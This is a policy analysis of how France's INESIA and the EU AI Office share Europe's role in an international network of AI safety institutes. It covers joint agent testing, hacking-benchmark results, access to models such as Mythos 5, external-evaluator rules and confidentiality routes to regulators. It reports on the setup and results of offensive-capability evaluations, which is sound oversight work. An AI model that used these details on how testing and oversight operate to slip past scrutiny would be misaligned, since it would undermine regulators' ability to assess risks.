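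The French team tried the new version on a different model, hosted on its own computers, as a proof of concept. Seah and colleagues left this trial out of the main safety findings but adopted its general lesson that testers need more than a pass or fail mark. In the main test, the two grading models gave different marks from humans on 15 to 41 per cent of tasks, depending on the model and language, and were usually too lenient.

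France also translated the material into French, reviewed the French results and, with Australia, proposed extra measures. *International joint testing exercise*, UK AISI's summary, credits France and Kenya with "new tasks and tools". This overstates France's contribution, because its 13 fraud tasks came from AgentDojo, an existing public test environment, while Kenya wrote its ten tasks for the exercise.

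Seah and colleagues label the French participant "France AISI". This label does not show how INESIA's four member organisations shared the work, or whether the defence secretariat or the economy ministry had any say in it.

### July 2025: the AI Office's hacking tests

The UK led the other half of the exercise and ran the tests with Australia and the AI Office. They gave two open-source models the 40 Cybench tasks and 79 tasks from a second benchmark, Intercode. These are "capture the flag" puzzles, in which the agent has to break into a practice system and find a hidden piece of text.

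The three teams first ran the same baseline to check that their set-ups were consistent. Each task got ten attempts, with a limit of 2.5 million tokens, the small pieces of text that a model reads and writes. Each team then changed settings such as the token limit, the instructions, the available tools or the temperature, which controls how random the model's output is. UK AISI does not break these changes down by member, so it is unclear which results came from the AI Office. The AI Office also helped analyse the transcripts, with Australia, Canada, Kenya and South Korea.

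The teams combined the results in a statistical model that grouped tasks within benchmarks and estimated the effect of each setting. The choice of benchmark had by far the largest effect. Changing the instructions or removing one tool had no significant effect.

Doubling Model E's token limit to 5 million hardly improved its success rate on Cybench, although the model had run out of tokens in about 81 per cent of its failed attempts. It spent the extra tokens on approaches that didn't work. Going from five attempts per task to ten also did little to reduce the uncertainty.

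The testers' own test environment also had faults, such as missing files, and the models ran into them in 13 to 40 per cent of the tasks they failed. These tasks could still be solved by another route, but the scores may underestimate what the models could do.

The official accounts contradict each other on the effect of temperature. Seah and colleagues found that Model E did worse at higher temperatures while Model F was largely unaffected, but UK AISI's summary reports the reverse. The summary probably swapped the labels, since the full report gives the details and suggests that Model F was largely unaffected because its other settings already limited its randomness. Anyone relying on the summary alone would adjust the temperature of the wrong model.

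These results are useful to the AI Office, which would have to choose token limits and numbers of attempts for its own evaluations under Article 92. A provider facing a bad result would challenge those choices first. The exercise gave the Office's staff experience with such questions a year before the Commission's enforcement powers took effect. However, the findings come from two models and may not apply to stronger ones.

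The European Commission's *AI Office contributes to the third-joint testing exercise of the International Network* (2025) describes the AI Office as having "deep technical expertise" and stresses that it was one of the three members that ran the hacking tests. It doesn't mention France. The French team has no recorded role in those tests, even though France had supplied a hacking benchmark five months earlier and its cybersecurity agency belongs to INESIA.

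The two European members therefore did different work in July 2025. The work on data leaks and fraud needed people who could translate into French and review the results, and the network's members split the analysis of the hacking tests to make good use of their resources. This would have produced the same pattern even if Paris and Brussels had not agreed on a division of labour.

The Network's accounts of its 2026 meetings report no fourth exercise of this kind, but some members have continued testing together in smaller groups. Singapore AISI and its Korean counterpart, with no European member taking part, tested whether agents leak data in 12 realistic office and customer-service tasks. They found that an agent can complete a task correctly and still mishandle the data.

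### Statements and guidance in the Network's name

The AI Office's clearest influence on a text was at the founding meeting in San Francisco. It and the UK coordinated the Network's joint statement on risk assessment, according to the European Commission's *Fostering global AI safety* (2024). Under the statement, assessments should be actionable, transparent, comprehensive, iterative and reproducible, and should involve a range of interested groups.

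Whoever coordinates a text for ten members has some influence, because they usually propose wording and decide which comments need another round, but they have no mandate to speak for any member. A NIST fact sheet on the meeting lists France and the European Union as separate members and attributes the statement to the Network as a whole. It also notes that each member works within its "own unique context", which allows a regulator and a research institute to use the same principles differently.

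At the same meeting, the Network presented a research agenda on AI-generated content, backed by more than $11 million. NIST's list of funders includes the United States, Australia, South Korea and several foundations, but not the Commission or France.

In February 2026, the UK AI Security Institute published the network's consensus on automated evaluations, which grew out of talks in San Diego the previous December. It lists eight points of agreement and five open questions. The members agreed that testers should consider different languages and cultures. The exercise of February 2025 had given them good reason to think so. They could not agree on how flexible a template for test reports should be. The text is unsigned and doesn't attribute positions to individual members.

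The American institute, now called CAISI, claimed more credit for its part. In NIST's *International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation, and Science Publishes Consensus Areas* (2026), it wrote that the preliminary consensus "reflects many of CAISI's ongoing efforts", including its draft guidance on benchmarks. The Network's first guide for outside testers, *Best Practice* (2026), published in July, names that guidance as the most notable of the documents it builds on and mentions the EU's code of practice in a footnote.

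The guide appeared when the Network met in Seoul, alongside a large machine-learning conference. It covers only how to run a test and excludes the interpretation of results. So for now the Network has avoided the subject on which French and EU views would be most likely to conflict.

Members signed articles individually only when they wrote about the open questions. In its article, INESIA advises testers with limited resources to establish first which decision a test will inform and which result would change that decision, and to start with a light test before a thorough one. The UK AI Security Institute's account of the Seoul meeting lists this article with those from Singapore and Canada, but omits the one by the AI Office's safety unit, which Innovation, Science and Economic Development Canada includes in the same series. The AI Office's article may simply not have been ready. Both accounts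 present INESIA as the French institute, not as a European one.

No known text makes either European member the other's spokesperson, and the published accounts do not explain how the two prepare for meetings. Singapore AISI's *How should evaluators test AI systems (as opposed to models)?* (2026) calls the San Diego gathering a "Directors' meeting", so senior staff evidently discuss the Network's work in person. The Network does not publish the emails, drafts or minutes that would show whether the directors from Paris and Brussels had compared their positions beforehand.

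### Do two seats give Europe more weight?

The Network has published no voting rules, and its texts refer to consensus. If it did vote, two of the ten seats would give Europe a fifth of the votes. Under consensus, a second European delegate can support the first or raise another objection, and can also reveal that Europeans disagree.

The record suggests that influence comes mostly from contributing something the other members can use. The United States has one seat and skipped the largest joint exercise, but its draft guidance shaped two of the Network's texts. The AI Office influenced the risk statement by coordinating it, and France influenced the second exercise because it owned a benchmark. None of this required two European seats, and the published evidence doesn't show that having two gave Europe more influence, though private discussions may have gone differently.

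There is better evidence that Europe contributes more capacity with two teams than it would with one. The French team had a benchmark that other members could not simply download, and its grading method addressed a weakness in the July 2025 tests. The AI Office was one of only three members that ran the hacking tests.

This capacity arguably comes from France's institute rather than its seat. The Commission could include French specialists in the Union's delegation, much as the Council has arranged for national representatives under the AI convention. That would probably work for translation and for reviewing answers, but it is less certain to work for a confidential hacking benchmark. With its own seat, the French state can decide directly who sees such material and on what terms, which may matter a great deal to a body steered by a defence secretariat.

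Staff time is the hardest to judge. The reports on the second and third exercises name dozens of contributors but not their employers or hours, so readers can't calculate how much work each member did. Both delegations also have to read the same drafts and attend the same meetings, which must account for some of the additional time a second delegation spends.

In the published exercises, the AI Office and the French bodies have never both run the same test, so they have not used their two teams to check each other's results. Singapore corrected a maths score by more than six points in 2024 because two other institutes had tested the same model and their numbers didn't match. The AI Office and INESIA could both test an open model and compare their scores. If the scores differed, they could look for the cause together before the AI Office relied on a similar test in a case against a company.

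## Voluntary testing by national institutes alongside EU enforcement

INESIA can download and test an open model without asking anyone, but it needs a company's permission to test a model the company has not yet released. The company knows that the Commission enforces the law on the same model.

Cooperation is voluntary if either side may refuse without penalty. A developer may decline testing by INESIA, and INESIA may end the talks if the developer wants a veto over what INESIA publishes. A penalty here means a disadvantage, such as a fine, that someone with power imposes because of the refusal. A developer that declines government testing also loses the chance to advertise that its model was tested, but missing out on a benefit is not a penalty in this sense.

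Whether testing is voluntary is less clear in some cases, such as if the French government decided to buy only models that INESIA had tested. Customers often set conditions, so a company with few public contracts in France would still have a real choice about testing, but one that depended on those contracts would have much less choice.

### When the Commission could compel access anyway

By this definition, a developer's cooperation with INESIA stays voluntary even though the Commission can compel access to the same model. The fine for refusing access applies only to the Commission's own evaluations. The Commission also needs its own grounds for an evaluation, and a company's refusal to work with INESIA is not one of them.

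A national institute can still use the Commission's power as a threat. INESIA cannot order an evaluation, but one of its officials could hint that the AI Office will take an interest in companies that refuse one. A company may not know how much influence the official has in Brussels, and if it gives in to the hint, its cooperation is only formally voluntary.

A case without any threat is harder to classify. A company might refuse testing by a national institute when no other outsider has tested the model, and the AI Office might then open an evaluation because it has too little information. The refusal contributed to the evaluation, but cooperation was still voluntary, because the company could have used another outside tester and an evaluation is not a finding of wrongdoing. A sensible company would nonetheless consider the possibility of an evaluation before refusing.

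The code of practice further limits the choice for its signatories by requiring independent external evaluators for models with systemic risk. Appendix 3.5 of the code's safety chapter, which appears in the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, allows only two exceptions. A company doesn't need an outside evaluator if the model is similar to, or safer than, one that has already gone through the process. It is also excused if it looked early enough and found nobody qualified, for example after a public call that stayed open for 20 business days, but it must then account for the extra uncertainty when deciding whether the risks are acceptable.

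A signatory can refuse INESIA without penalty as long as it engages another evaluator, just as a company that must have its accounts audited may choose its auditor. If it engages nobody after turning down a qualified and willing INESIA, it would struggle to argue that it had found no evaluator.

### ENISA's access to Mythos 5 and GPT-6 Astra

The most prominent European access case of 2026 involved ENISA, an EU agency, rather than a national institute. Anthropic's Mythos 5 is exceptionally good at finding weaknesses in computer systems, and from June the company released it only to a limited number of approved partners. Anthropic promised ENISA access around then, according to Nieuws.nl's *EU-cyberwaakhond test Anthropic’s Mythos 5 AI* (2026). ENISA got access three months after the first partners, according to the headline of Euronews' *The EU got access to Anthropic's most powerful model,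 three months later* (2026).

Commission spokesman Thomas Regnier confirmed on 10 September that ENISA had Mythos 5 "and is now testing it". AFP reported his remarks, which appear in The New Indian Express' *EU's cybersecurity agency tests Mythos AI model after Anthropic grants access* (2026). He added that ENISA had earlier received OpenAI's latest models, including GPT-6 Astra, but did not mention any tests of them.

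Regnier attributed the result to "constructive engagement with Anthropic". By then the Commission had held the power to compel access for more than five weeks, but only to check compliance or investigate systemic risk. ENISA was testing how well Mythos finds vulnerabilities. The Commission could not lawfully order an evaluation just to get its cybersecurity agency a useful model, so even at EU level some access depends on a company's consent.

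That consent was also limited. Nieuws.nl reported that ENISA still had no access to the newer version, Mythos 5.1. Regnier's statement concerned only ENISA, and INESIA or DE-AISI would probably need their own agreements, because a company's consent to one agency using a hacking tool does not extend to others.

Mythos mattered to national governments too. Wählisch recalls that DE-AISI gained wider attention in Germany during a public debate about whether attackers could use Mythos against the country's financial system.

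In its July action plan, the European Commission complained that access to such models depends on "provider-specific and often non-European decisions" and that the criteria are often opaque. It plans to publish a "Blueprint" with ENISA by the end of 2026, setting out how providers can decide which European organisations get access to advanced cyber capabilities, with criteria for national authorities, hospitals and other operators of critical infrastructure, security firms and researchers. The Blueprint should also cover what to do if a company or foreign government withdraws access, and help organisations with access to the same model share what they learn.

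The Blueprint will not create new obligations for providers. If it works, a national institute could cite published criteria when a company turns down its request, but the company could still refuse.

### Does enforcement scare companies away?

A company's lawyer could advise against letting national institutes test its models because of the Commission's powers. INESIA needs the company's consent to test an unreleased model, and whatever it learns may reach the AI Office. The Commission can then order changes or impose a fine. The company can avoid this risk by refusing the test, which has no legal consequences. If companies follow this advice, Europe will know less about new models than it would if the Commission had no such powers.

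INESIA can test some models without the developer's consent, including open models and the many commercial ones it can buy access to like any other customer. The argument about consent therefore applies to unreleased models and to deeper forms of access, such as access to a version without safeguards or to the model's hidden reasoning. These matter a great deal for security, because a government that learns of a new hacking ability only on release day has no time to prepare.

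Findings from a national institute's tests may reach the AI Office, though confidentiality can block some of the routes. Defenders of national institutes often point out that the institutes cannot fine anyone, but this does little to reassure a company that fears the AI Office rather than the institute itself.

A dangerous capability found in voluntary testing is not in itself an infringement of the Act. Providers must assess and reduce systemic risks, so a company that learns from INESIA that its model can break into hospital networks, and then adds effective safeguards, has done what the law requires. It risks a fine mainly if it ignores or hides the finding. There will be disputes about whether a safeguard is good enough, and a cautious company may not want a government report on file when they arise. But a lawyer's advice to refuse testing for fear of fines is most attractive to a company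 that does not intend to fix what INESIA might find.

A company that refuses testing by INESIA also conceals less than the lawyer assumes, because signatories of the code must already give the AI Office a detailed Model Report by the time they release a model. The report contains all evaluation results relevant to understanding the systemic risks, describes how the testers brought out the model's abilities, and includes at least five randomly chosen samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant evaluation. The AI Office can ask for more samples. The company may omit information only where national security laws require it.

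This disclosure has gaps. The commitments bind only companies that signed, and the chairs who drafted the safety chapter assumed that only five to 15 providers would have systemic-risk duties. More importantly, a company can report only what it knows. INESIA might find an attack that the company's testers missed, and the company would then have to address and report it.

A cynical company might prefer not to know what INESIA's tests would find. This would be risky for a signatory, which has committed to drawing out a model's abilities at least as well as the relevant attackers could. If criminals later discovered abilities that INESIA would have found, the company would have to explain why its own tests missed them.

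Developers can also gain if testing finds a weakness early enough, because fixing it before release is usually cheaper than restricting a model that thousands of businesses already use. The code treats at least 20 business days as appropriate for most evaluations of systemic risk. If INESIA gets access only three days before launch, the company is likely to receive a worrying result that it has no time to examine, which makes the lawyer's case for refusing much stronger.

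The access cases of 2026 do not settle whether the EU's enforcement powers make companies less willing to share models. Anthropic promised ENISA access before the Commission's powers took effect, and ENISA had the model by September, after they took effect. The powers evidently did not prevent access and may have encouraged it, but ENISA does not enforce the AI Act. According to Martino Lena, the British institute did not get Mythos 5.1 before release, although the EU's enforcement rules do not apply to the institute, so companies have other reasons for withholding models. Nobody has published a comparison of how often companies refuse institutes inside and outside the EU.

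Enforcement probably discourages some access, mainly when a company has an unreleased model and no clear promise about who will see the test results. Governments can make that promise without weakening the Commission's powers. They first need to decide what they can honestly promise, which depends on how a finding could be passed to other bodies.

### How a finding could reach the AI Office

If INESIA publishes a result, the AI Office can read it like anyone else. A confidential result needs another route.

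The simplest way for the Commission to get an INESIA report is to ask for it. The Commission can demand information from a model's provider but not from INESIA. If INESIA has given the report to the provider, though, the Commission can demand it from the provider, as long as it needs the report for its supervision. A confidentiality clause between the provider and INESIA would be a poor defence against such a demand. INESIA therefore should not promise a provider that the AI Office will never see a report the provider holds.

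The Commission can also approach the French government and invoke the duty of sincere cooperation. France would find it hard to justify an outright refusal if the Commission needed the result to investigate a serious risk. It could rely on Article 346 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union, which allows a member state to withhold information if it considers disclosure contrary to its essential security interests. That argument would be plausible for a test on a military network, but much less so for a routine comparison of chatbots.

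No court has decided whether sincere cooperation obliges INESIA to report a finding from AI testing before anyone asks. The Act does not create a general duty to forward every result, and such a duty would make confidential testing almost impossible. The case for a duty is much stronger if INESIA knows that a company is about to release a dangerous model unchanged and that the Commission is unaware of the danger. A state can hardly escape a treaty duty by signing a contract with a company, so an access agreement should include a confidentiality exception for such cases from the start.

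A third possibility is the scientific panel, which can send the AI Office a formal alert about a model. Under *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2025/454* (2025), the panel has at most 60 members, normally including one to three nationals of each member state. Members serve in a personal capacity, so a researcher from INESIA could join but INESIA itself could not.

Panel members may start work on an alert on their own initiative. They can also ask the Commission to demand information from a provider if they have a rapporteur and the support of at least a third of the members (20 on a full panel). The AI Office then decides whether the request is necessary and proportionate.

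This route works well for published findings but badly for confidential ones. A researcher who learned of a weakness at INESIA under a promise of confidentiality is still bound by that promise after joining the panel. The panel can hold a hearing to gather evidence if at least three members want one, but it has to publish who took part and what it concluded. INESIA could use a hearing to explain why a new type of test is needed, but not to reveal a flaw in an unreleased model.

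The fourth route is Measure 7.4 of the code of practice, under which the provider itself passes on any available reports from the evaluators it used under Appendix 3.5. In its action plan, the European Commission describes these reports as support for the AI Office's regulatory work, so they are not a private exchange between scientists.

Measure 7.4 applies only as far as existing confidentiality obligations allow. This exception makes more sense as protection for other people's secrets, such as INESIA's unpublished test questions or information that a third company supplied. If it also covered a strict secrecy clause that a company wrote into its own agreement with INESIA, the company could refuse to give the AI Office the report and so opt out of the measure by contract. That would fit badly with the code's rule of interpretation, which puts the assessment and reduction of systemic risk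 first.

A test outside Appendix 3.5 does not fall under Measure 7.4. If INESIA tested a model purely to advise the French government and told the company what it found, the company would not have to attach INESIA's report. It would probably still have to mention the result, because the Model Report must cover all evaluation results relevant to the systemic risks. If the company had only INESIA's conclusion and no transcripts, the AI Office would get much less detail.

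Information does not flow back to the institutes in the same way. Under the full text in Zacherl's *Code of Practice* (2025), national authorities can obtain a model's documentation through the AI Office only when their supervisory tasks strictly require it. INESIA has no such tasks, so it has to ask the company for the documentation.

### Can a national institute be an external evaluator?

The code defines an "independent external" evaluator as a natural or legal person that does not depend on the provider for money, operations or management and reaches its conclusions without the provider's control. This definition does not exclude public bodies.

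INESIA would have difficulty taking on the work because it is not a legal person. Inria or LNE, which are legal persons, could do it instead, or the French state could do it on behalf of ANSSI and PEReN. DE-AISI has the same problem while it remains virtual.

The code separates government input from independent external evaluations by type, so the same government could provide both. Signatories have to describe whether input from "external actors, including governments" influences their decision to go ahead with a model, and they report the results of independent external evaluations separately. A minister who phones a company to ask for a delay is giving government input, whereas a state laboratory that tests the model for the company is evaluating it.

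Under the code, an evaluator also needs expertise in the particular systemic risk, experience of testing models, proper information security and, where necessary, an agreement to protect commercial secrets. ANSSI's specialists would have a strong case for qualifying on cyberattacks, but the same team might not qualify on biological risks.

The AI Office is working on a more formal test, and on 15 July 2026 it presented a proposed system for scoring evaluators to experts from 19 organisations. The European Commission's *Requirements for qualified independent external evaluators of General-Purpose AI models*, published in October, describes independence as freedom from the provider's managerial, financial or operational influence, but does not mention independence from a government. Participants suggested changes to the criteria for financial and management independence, and the AI Office may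 still revise its views.

Checks on an evaluator's independence should start with the provider's influence, but a government can also have interests of its own. Suppose a French state bank owned part of an AI company and INESIA evaluated the company's model. INESIA could meet the code's definition because it would not depend on the company, but the French state would lose money if a bad report reduced the company's value. The scoring system should cover such holdings, at least by requiring evaluators to disclose them.

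Institute staff who qualify under the code to evaluate for providers would not automatically qualify for other roles. In its invitation to the July workshop, the European Commission excluded the requirements for the scientific panel and for the experts it appoints to carry out its own evaluations. An Inria engineer could therefore be accepted as a provider's evaluator without qualifying as a Commission expert.

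On balance, a national institute with a suitable legal form can count as an external evaluator, although the AI Office has not confirmed this. An institute may not want the role, because it would gain better access but become more closely connected with enforcement.

| | Evaluator for the provider under Appendix 3.5 | Voluntary test for the French state |
|---|---|---|
| Provider's freedom to refuse INESIA | Yes, but it normally needs another evaluator | Yes |
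| Access | Adequate for the risk, including a version with few safeguards where appropriate | Whatever the agreement provides |
| Time | At least 20 business days for most tests | Whatever the agreement provides |
| Monitoring by the provider | No storing or analysis of test runs without INESIA's permission | Whatever the agreement provides |
| Report to the AI Office | Goes with the Model Report, within the limits of confidentiality | Not automatic, but the provider must report relevant results |
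| Publication | INESIA keeps control over its findings | Whatever the agreement provides |

An institute can reasonably do both scientific exchanges and external evaluations under the code, but it should tell the company which one it is doing before the test begins. If INESIA promised a purely scientific exchange and the company later presented INESIA's report as an external evaluation, the AI Office would receive a document that INESIA had not written for a regulator.

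### Agreements with other institutes

National institutes also make voluntary arrangements with each other. The UK AI Safety Institute's *Announcing the UK and France AI Research Institutes’ collaboration* describes the oldest one involving France. The institute, since renamed the AI Security Institute, and Inria agreed to work together to advance research on AI safety. Inria is now one of INESIA's four members, but INESIA is not a party to the agreement, which does not bind the other members, ANSSI, LNE and PEReN. A research partnership also does not commit the partners to exchange confidential results about a company's model.

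Germany has issued joint statements with Britain and France and has an agreement on cooperation between DE-AISI and INESIA. According to Pralle and colleagues, the German government has also stressed that its institute should complement rather than duplicate enforcement of the AI Act.

Under these arrangements, institutes can share methods more easily than findings. If Inria develops a better way to measure hacking ability, it can send the code to London or Berlin without revealing anything about a particular company. A finding about an unreleased model comes from an institute's relationship with a company that is not a party to the agreement between the institutes. Pralle and colleagues also note that the Seoul Statement of 2024, which encouraged countries to set up institutes, referred to testing "commercially and publicly available AI systems". Its signatories were evidently not thinking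 mainly of unreleased models.

A company that trusts INESIA with a model might object if INESIA shared the result with DE-AISI, whose core staff come from two regulators. INESIA can promise to handle the company's information carefully, but it can promise the same of a foreign partner only if that partner has accepted equivalent rules.

### A cyber finding before release

Suppose an American company that has signed the code plans to release a new systemic-risk model in the EU in six weeks and gives INESIA access to it. After three weeks, INESIA finds that the model can take over a simulated hospital network without human help. The British institute hears that INESIA has found something important and asks for the result.

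The company was allowed but not required to give INESIA access, and could have refused without a fine. One of INESIA's members or the French state signed the agreement, which should specify who may receive the results, including the AI Office and foreign institutes. INESIA is also acting as an external evaluator under the code only if the company engaged it as one and the AI Office accepts a public institute in that role. Whether the AI Office accepts this is not yet settled.

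INESIA will want to tell the company straight away, because the company can fix the problem only if it knows about it. The AI Act does not require INESIA to do so, though the access agreement probably does.

The company must then take the finding into account when it assesses the model's systemic risks. As a signatory, it may go ahead only if it judges those risks acceptable, so it might add safeguards, give the model only to vetted users at first, or postpone the release. It then has to test again. It must also give the AI Office its Model Report by the release date. If the AI Office considers that the company is acting in good faith, the full report can arrive up to 15 business days late, but the company must promptly send an interim report explaining why it considers the risks acceptable.

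The AI Office might therefore hear nothing about the hospital test during the three weeks before release. INESIA may tell it earlier if the agreement allows this or the company consents. If the agreement forbids it, it is unsettled whether INESIA may still do so. INESIA would have good reason to wait while the company was repairing the model. If the company announced that it would release the model unchanged, waiting would be very hard to reconcile with France's duty to assist the Union, and INESIA should warn the AI Office.

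In the meantime, ANSSI has its own responsibility to French hospitals, which may be vulnerable to the same attack from other models. It is allowed to advise them to close the weakness without naming the company or the model, provided that it was entitled to see the result and the warning does not reveal protected information.

INESIA does not have to answer the British request. The United Kingdom is outside the Union, so sincere cooperation does not apply, and the Network's founding text contains no promise to hand over results. Inria's research partnership does not change this. INESIA may share the finding if the company agrees, but sharing it without that agreement would normally break INESIA's promise of confidentiality.

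INESIA can still send the UK institute the test method, if the method is INESIA's own and does not reveal the finding. It can also suggest that the UK institute ask the company directly, since the two may already have an access agreement. The company might well prefer this because it would know who had the information, but it could also refuse, and neither institute could compel it to answer.

France might classify the result as a state secret because the attack also works on military systems. French security authorities would then decide whether London could receive it, and the company's consent would no longer be enough. Signatories may also remove material from the Model Report when national security laws that apply to them require it, so an American company subject to French secrecy rules might have to leave out a finding that the Commission's AI Office needs. France would have to weigh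 its secrecy against its duty to help the Union, and no court has explained how to do that for an AI evaluation.

The most awkward outcome would be for INESIA to share the result with the British, with the company's consent, but not with the AI Office. No rule expressly requires France to tell the Commission first. But after sharing the result with a government outside the Union, France could not easily claim that confidentiality prevented it from informing the Commission. If the company agrees to disclosure to the British, INESIA should ask it to agree to disclosure to the AI Office at the same time.

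## One European voice or several

The European Union and all 27 of its member states belong to the World Trade Organization (WTO), and the Commission speaks for all of them at almost every meeting. Europe has a single voice there, meaning that one speaker states its position on a question and no other European delegate contradicts it in the same forum.

A single European seat doesn't guarantee a common position. If the Union held the only European seat in the Network and brought French and German specialists along, the specialists could still argue with each other in front of the other members. Several governments can also express a common position together, as the Council wanted 21 of them to do at the wine organisation's assembly in 2012.

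The EU and its member states can report different test results without taking different positions. Suppose the AI Office finds that a model solves 30 of 40 hacking tasks, while INESIA counts 24. They have no single European score to announce, because an average of 27 would describe neither test. The two teams can look for the cause of the gap without anybody's approval. They need an agreed European position only when another member asks for Europe's view on what should happen to the model.

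### The case for one voice

Other governments sometimes need a single answer from Europe. Suppose Japan's institute finds a dangerous ability in a model sold in Tokyo and Paris, and the Japanese government wants to know whether the EU will restrict it. If the AI Office calls the finding serious and France's INESIA calls it exaggerated, Japan cannot plan its response. The AI Office should answer, because it is part of the Commission, which enforces the rules, and a French reply would only be a guess about what the Commission will do.

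However, members of the Network mostly ask each other a different kind of question. An engineer in Singapore who wants to know why INESIA changed a grading question should talk to the person who changed it. A single European spokesperson would have to forward the engineer's query to Paris and relay the answer.

Supporters of one voice can also point out that a model provider has the same duties in Lisbon as in Helsinki, and that European officials should not describe those duties abroad in two different ways. This is a good reason for France not to present its own reading of the AI Act in the Network, but a weaker reason for it to say nothing, because INESIA does not apply the Act when it reports a result. EU competition law is also common to all member states, yet national authorities apply it alongside the Commission and represent themselves abroad.

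Conflicting results could also weaken enforcement. For example, the AI Office might ask a provider to improve its safeguards because its model broke into simulated hospital systems in 60 per cent of attempts, when INESIA had published a figure of 35 per cent. The provider's lawyers would then quote the lower French figure.

Silencing INESIA would not solve this problem. In the 2005 merger judgment *Commission v Tetra Laval* (C-12/03 P), the Court of Justice held that EU judges must check whether the Commission's evidence is accurate, reliable and consistent, and contains all the relevant information. If the Commission knew of the French result and ignored it, it would be in a worse position once the result came out. The AI Office needs to hear about INESIA's figure early enough for the two teams to find out why their results differ. If the teams end up agreeing, two independent results will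 be harder for the provider to challenge than one.

Companies and foreign governments can also exploit a split. A company that dislikes the AI Office's view may seek a more favourable one from a member state's government, particularly one that wants its own AI industry to grow. A foreign government that wants looser guidance can quote whichever European delegate agrees with it. This is probably the best argument for one voice, because it holds even if both European teams do their tests perfectly. But removing France's seat would only partly help, since companies could still contact the French government directly.

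### The case for several voices

Diplomats usually speak with one voice because they are bargaining, and the other side can exploit an open disagreement. Members of a technical forum don't bargain in this way. If INESIA doubts a grading method that the AI Office likes, the other members are better off hearing the doubt before they adopt the method.

Technical questions often involve choices about values. Martino Lena argues that better methods alone cannot settle what "harmful" or "good evaluation" means. Whoever sets the score that should cause alarm also decides how many false alarms to accept in order to miss fewer real dangers. Engineers can describe that trade-off, but it is not obvious that they should decide it for the whole European market. So far the Network has published guidance on running tests but not on interpreting the results, so the claim that it doesn't negotiate is mostly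 true for now.

The second common argument for several voices is that security expertise is national. The people who know how an attacker could get into the French power grid work for the French state, and France will not share their knowledge with a Commission delegate merely because the Union has a seat. This is a reason for France to control its own secrets, but not for it to have a separate say on how many attempts a model gets in a maths test. Expertise is also very uneven across the Union, and Latvia or Malta gains nothing from French specialists unless France shares what they learn.

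More members can also bring more capacity. France's contributions to the joint tests support this, although its specialists could have done some of the same work within a Union delegation. But if every member state took a seat, the Union and its members would hold 28 of the Network's 36 seats. The eight members from outside the Union would be unlikely to welcome that, and most of the new European members would have no institute to contribute.

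Neither side's argument therefore works for everything the Network does. It makes sense for Europe to speak with one voice about what European rules require and with several when comparing methods. Other international organisations have had to make a similar distinction, some for decades.

### Taking turns at the FAO and Codex Alimentarius

The European Community joined the UN's Food and Agriculture Organization (FAO) in 1991, after the FAO amended its constitution to admit regional organisations. The Community's member states kept their own memberships. When it joined, the Community had to declare the subjects over which its member states had transferred authority to it. The FAO presumes that the states keep authority over everything else.

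Before a meeting, the Union and its member states indicate who is competent for each agenda item and who will vote on it. Either the Union or the states vote on an item, but not both. When the Union votes, it casts as many votes as it has member states entitled to vote at that meeting. Both may speak on an item that mixes their competences, but only the voting side's position is considered in the decision. Other countries can therefore hear from several Europeans and still know whose view counts.

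The system can still break down inside the Union. In November 1993 the FAO was about to adopt an agreement to stop fishing vessels from escaping conservation rules on the high seas. The Council decided that the member states would vote on it. The Commission objected that conserving fish stocks was a matter for the Community alone, and took the Council to court.

In *Commission v Council* (C-25/94), the Court of Justice annulled the Council's decision in 1996. Two years before the vote, the Council and the Commission had agreed that the Commission would vote on mixed items whose main thrust lay within the Community's exclusive competence. The Court found that the fishing agreement was such an item. It also held that the arrangement put into practice the two institutions' duty to cooperate, and that they had meant it to be binding. An agreement about who speaks can therefore have legal consequences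 within the EU even if it looks informal.

Such a system is hard to keep up to date. In 2013, more than three years after the Lisbon Treaty had changed the Union's powers, the Commission was still proposing a new declaration of competences for the FAO.

Codex Alimentarius, the food standards commission that the FAO runs with the World Health Organization, covers a subject closer to AI evaluation. Its experts discuss how to measure contaminants and how much of a substance is acceptable in food. The Community joined in 2003 alongside its member states, and the Union takes turns with them there too. For each agenda item, the Union announces whether competence is its own or shared, and who votes.

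Codex standards are voluntary, but they matter in trade disputes because WTO law presumes that food safety measures conforming to them are lawful. In 2012 Codex voted 69 to 67 to adopt limits for residues of ractopamine, a drug that makes pigs and cattle leaner. The EU, which bans the drug, opposed the limits. The number of votes Europe has must be clear to everyone because it can decide a vote this close.

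The Network has no published voting rules, and no trade agreement refers to its guidance. A full declaration of competences before each meeting, as in the Codex system, would be a lot of paperwork for a discussion of prompts and token limits. It would also be difficult to write, because both the Union and its member states may do research, and neither prevents the other from doing so. The Codex system would become much more attractive if the Network set alarm thresholds that regulators or courts relied on.

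### Side by side in Basel and in the competition network

The Basel Committee on Banking Supervision sets international standards for banks, such as how much capital they must hold. Its members are 45 central banks and supervisors from 28 jurisdictions. Eight EU member states, including France and Germany, have seats, as does the European Central Bank (ECB). The Commission and the European Banking Authority are only observers. The committee decides by consensus, and its standards have no legal force until legislators adopt them.

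In November 2014 the ECB took over direct supervision of the largest banks in the euro area, but the French and German authorities kept their seats in Basel. This is evidence that central enforcement does not have to lead to a single European seat.

The committee nonetheless expects Europe to answer for its rules as a unit. In December 2014 it published an assessment of whether the EU, treated as one jurisdiction, had implemented the committee's standards. Several Europeans had taken part in the discussions, but the committee assessed a single set of European rules and graded them "materially non-compliant" overall.

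France could cite Basel to defend its seat in the Network, but national bank supervisors still supervise smaller banks themselves, whereas INESIA does not supervise any model provider. Basel standards also have an obvious route into EU legislation, and banks have a great deal of money at stake in the details, so discussions in Basel are closer to negotiation than a comparison of hacking tests is.

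A better lesson from banking may be how European and national supervisors work together between meetings. The ECB supervises each large bank through a joint team that includes staff from national authorities, so those authorities know the ECB's view of a bank long before anyone discusses banking standards in Basel. INESIA and the AI Office have no published equivalent of these teams.

The International Competition Network, founded in 2001, resembles the AI network most in how it works. Competition authorities use it to compare methods for tasks such as investigating cartels and reviewing mergers, and to write non-binding recommendations. The Commission and the national authorities of EU member states are all members. In 2013 Andreas Mundt, the head of Germany's competition authority, became chair of its steering group, and nobody had to treat his statements as the Union's position.

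European competition authorities can safely speak separately abroad because detailed rules coordinate their work within the EU. Under Regulation 1/2003, a national authority must inform the Commission when it starts investigating a case under EU competition law, and again at least 30 days before it adopts certain decisions. The authorities can exchange confidential evidence. If the Commission opens its own proceedings, the national authority loses its power to apply EU competition law to that case.

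National competition authorities' duties to the Commission, however, come with their enforcement powers. INESIA has no comparable powers, so it could not simply borrow these rules. A requirement to send every test result to the Commission would also deter companies that had agreed to voluntary testing. The habit of giving notice before going public would transfer well.

| Forum | Who represents Europe | Effect of its texts | Resemblance to the Network |
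|---|---|---|---|
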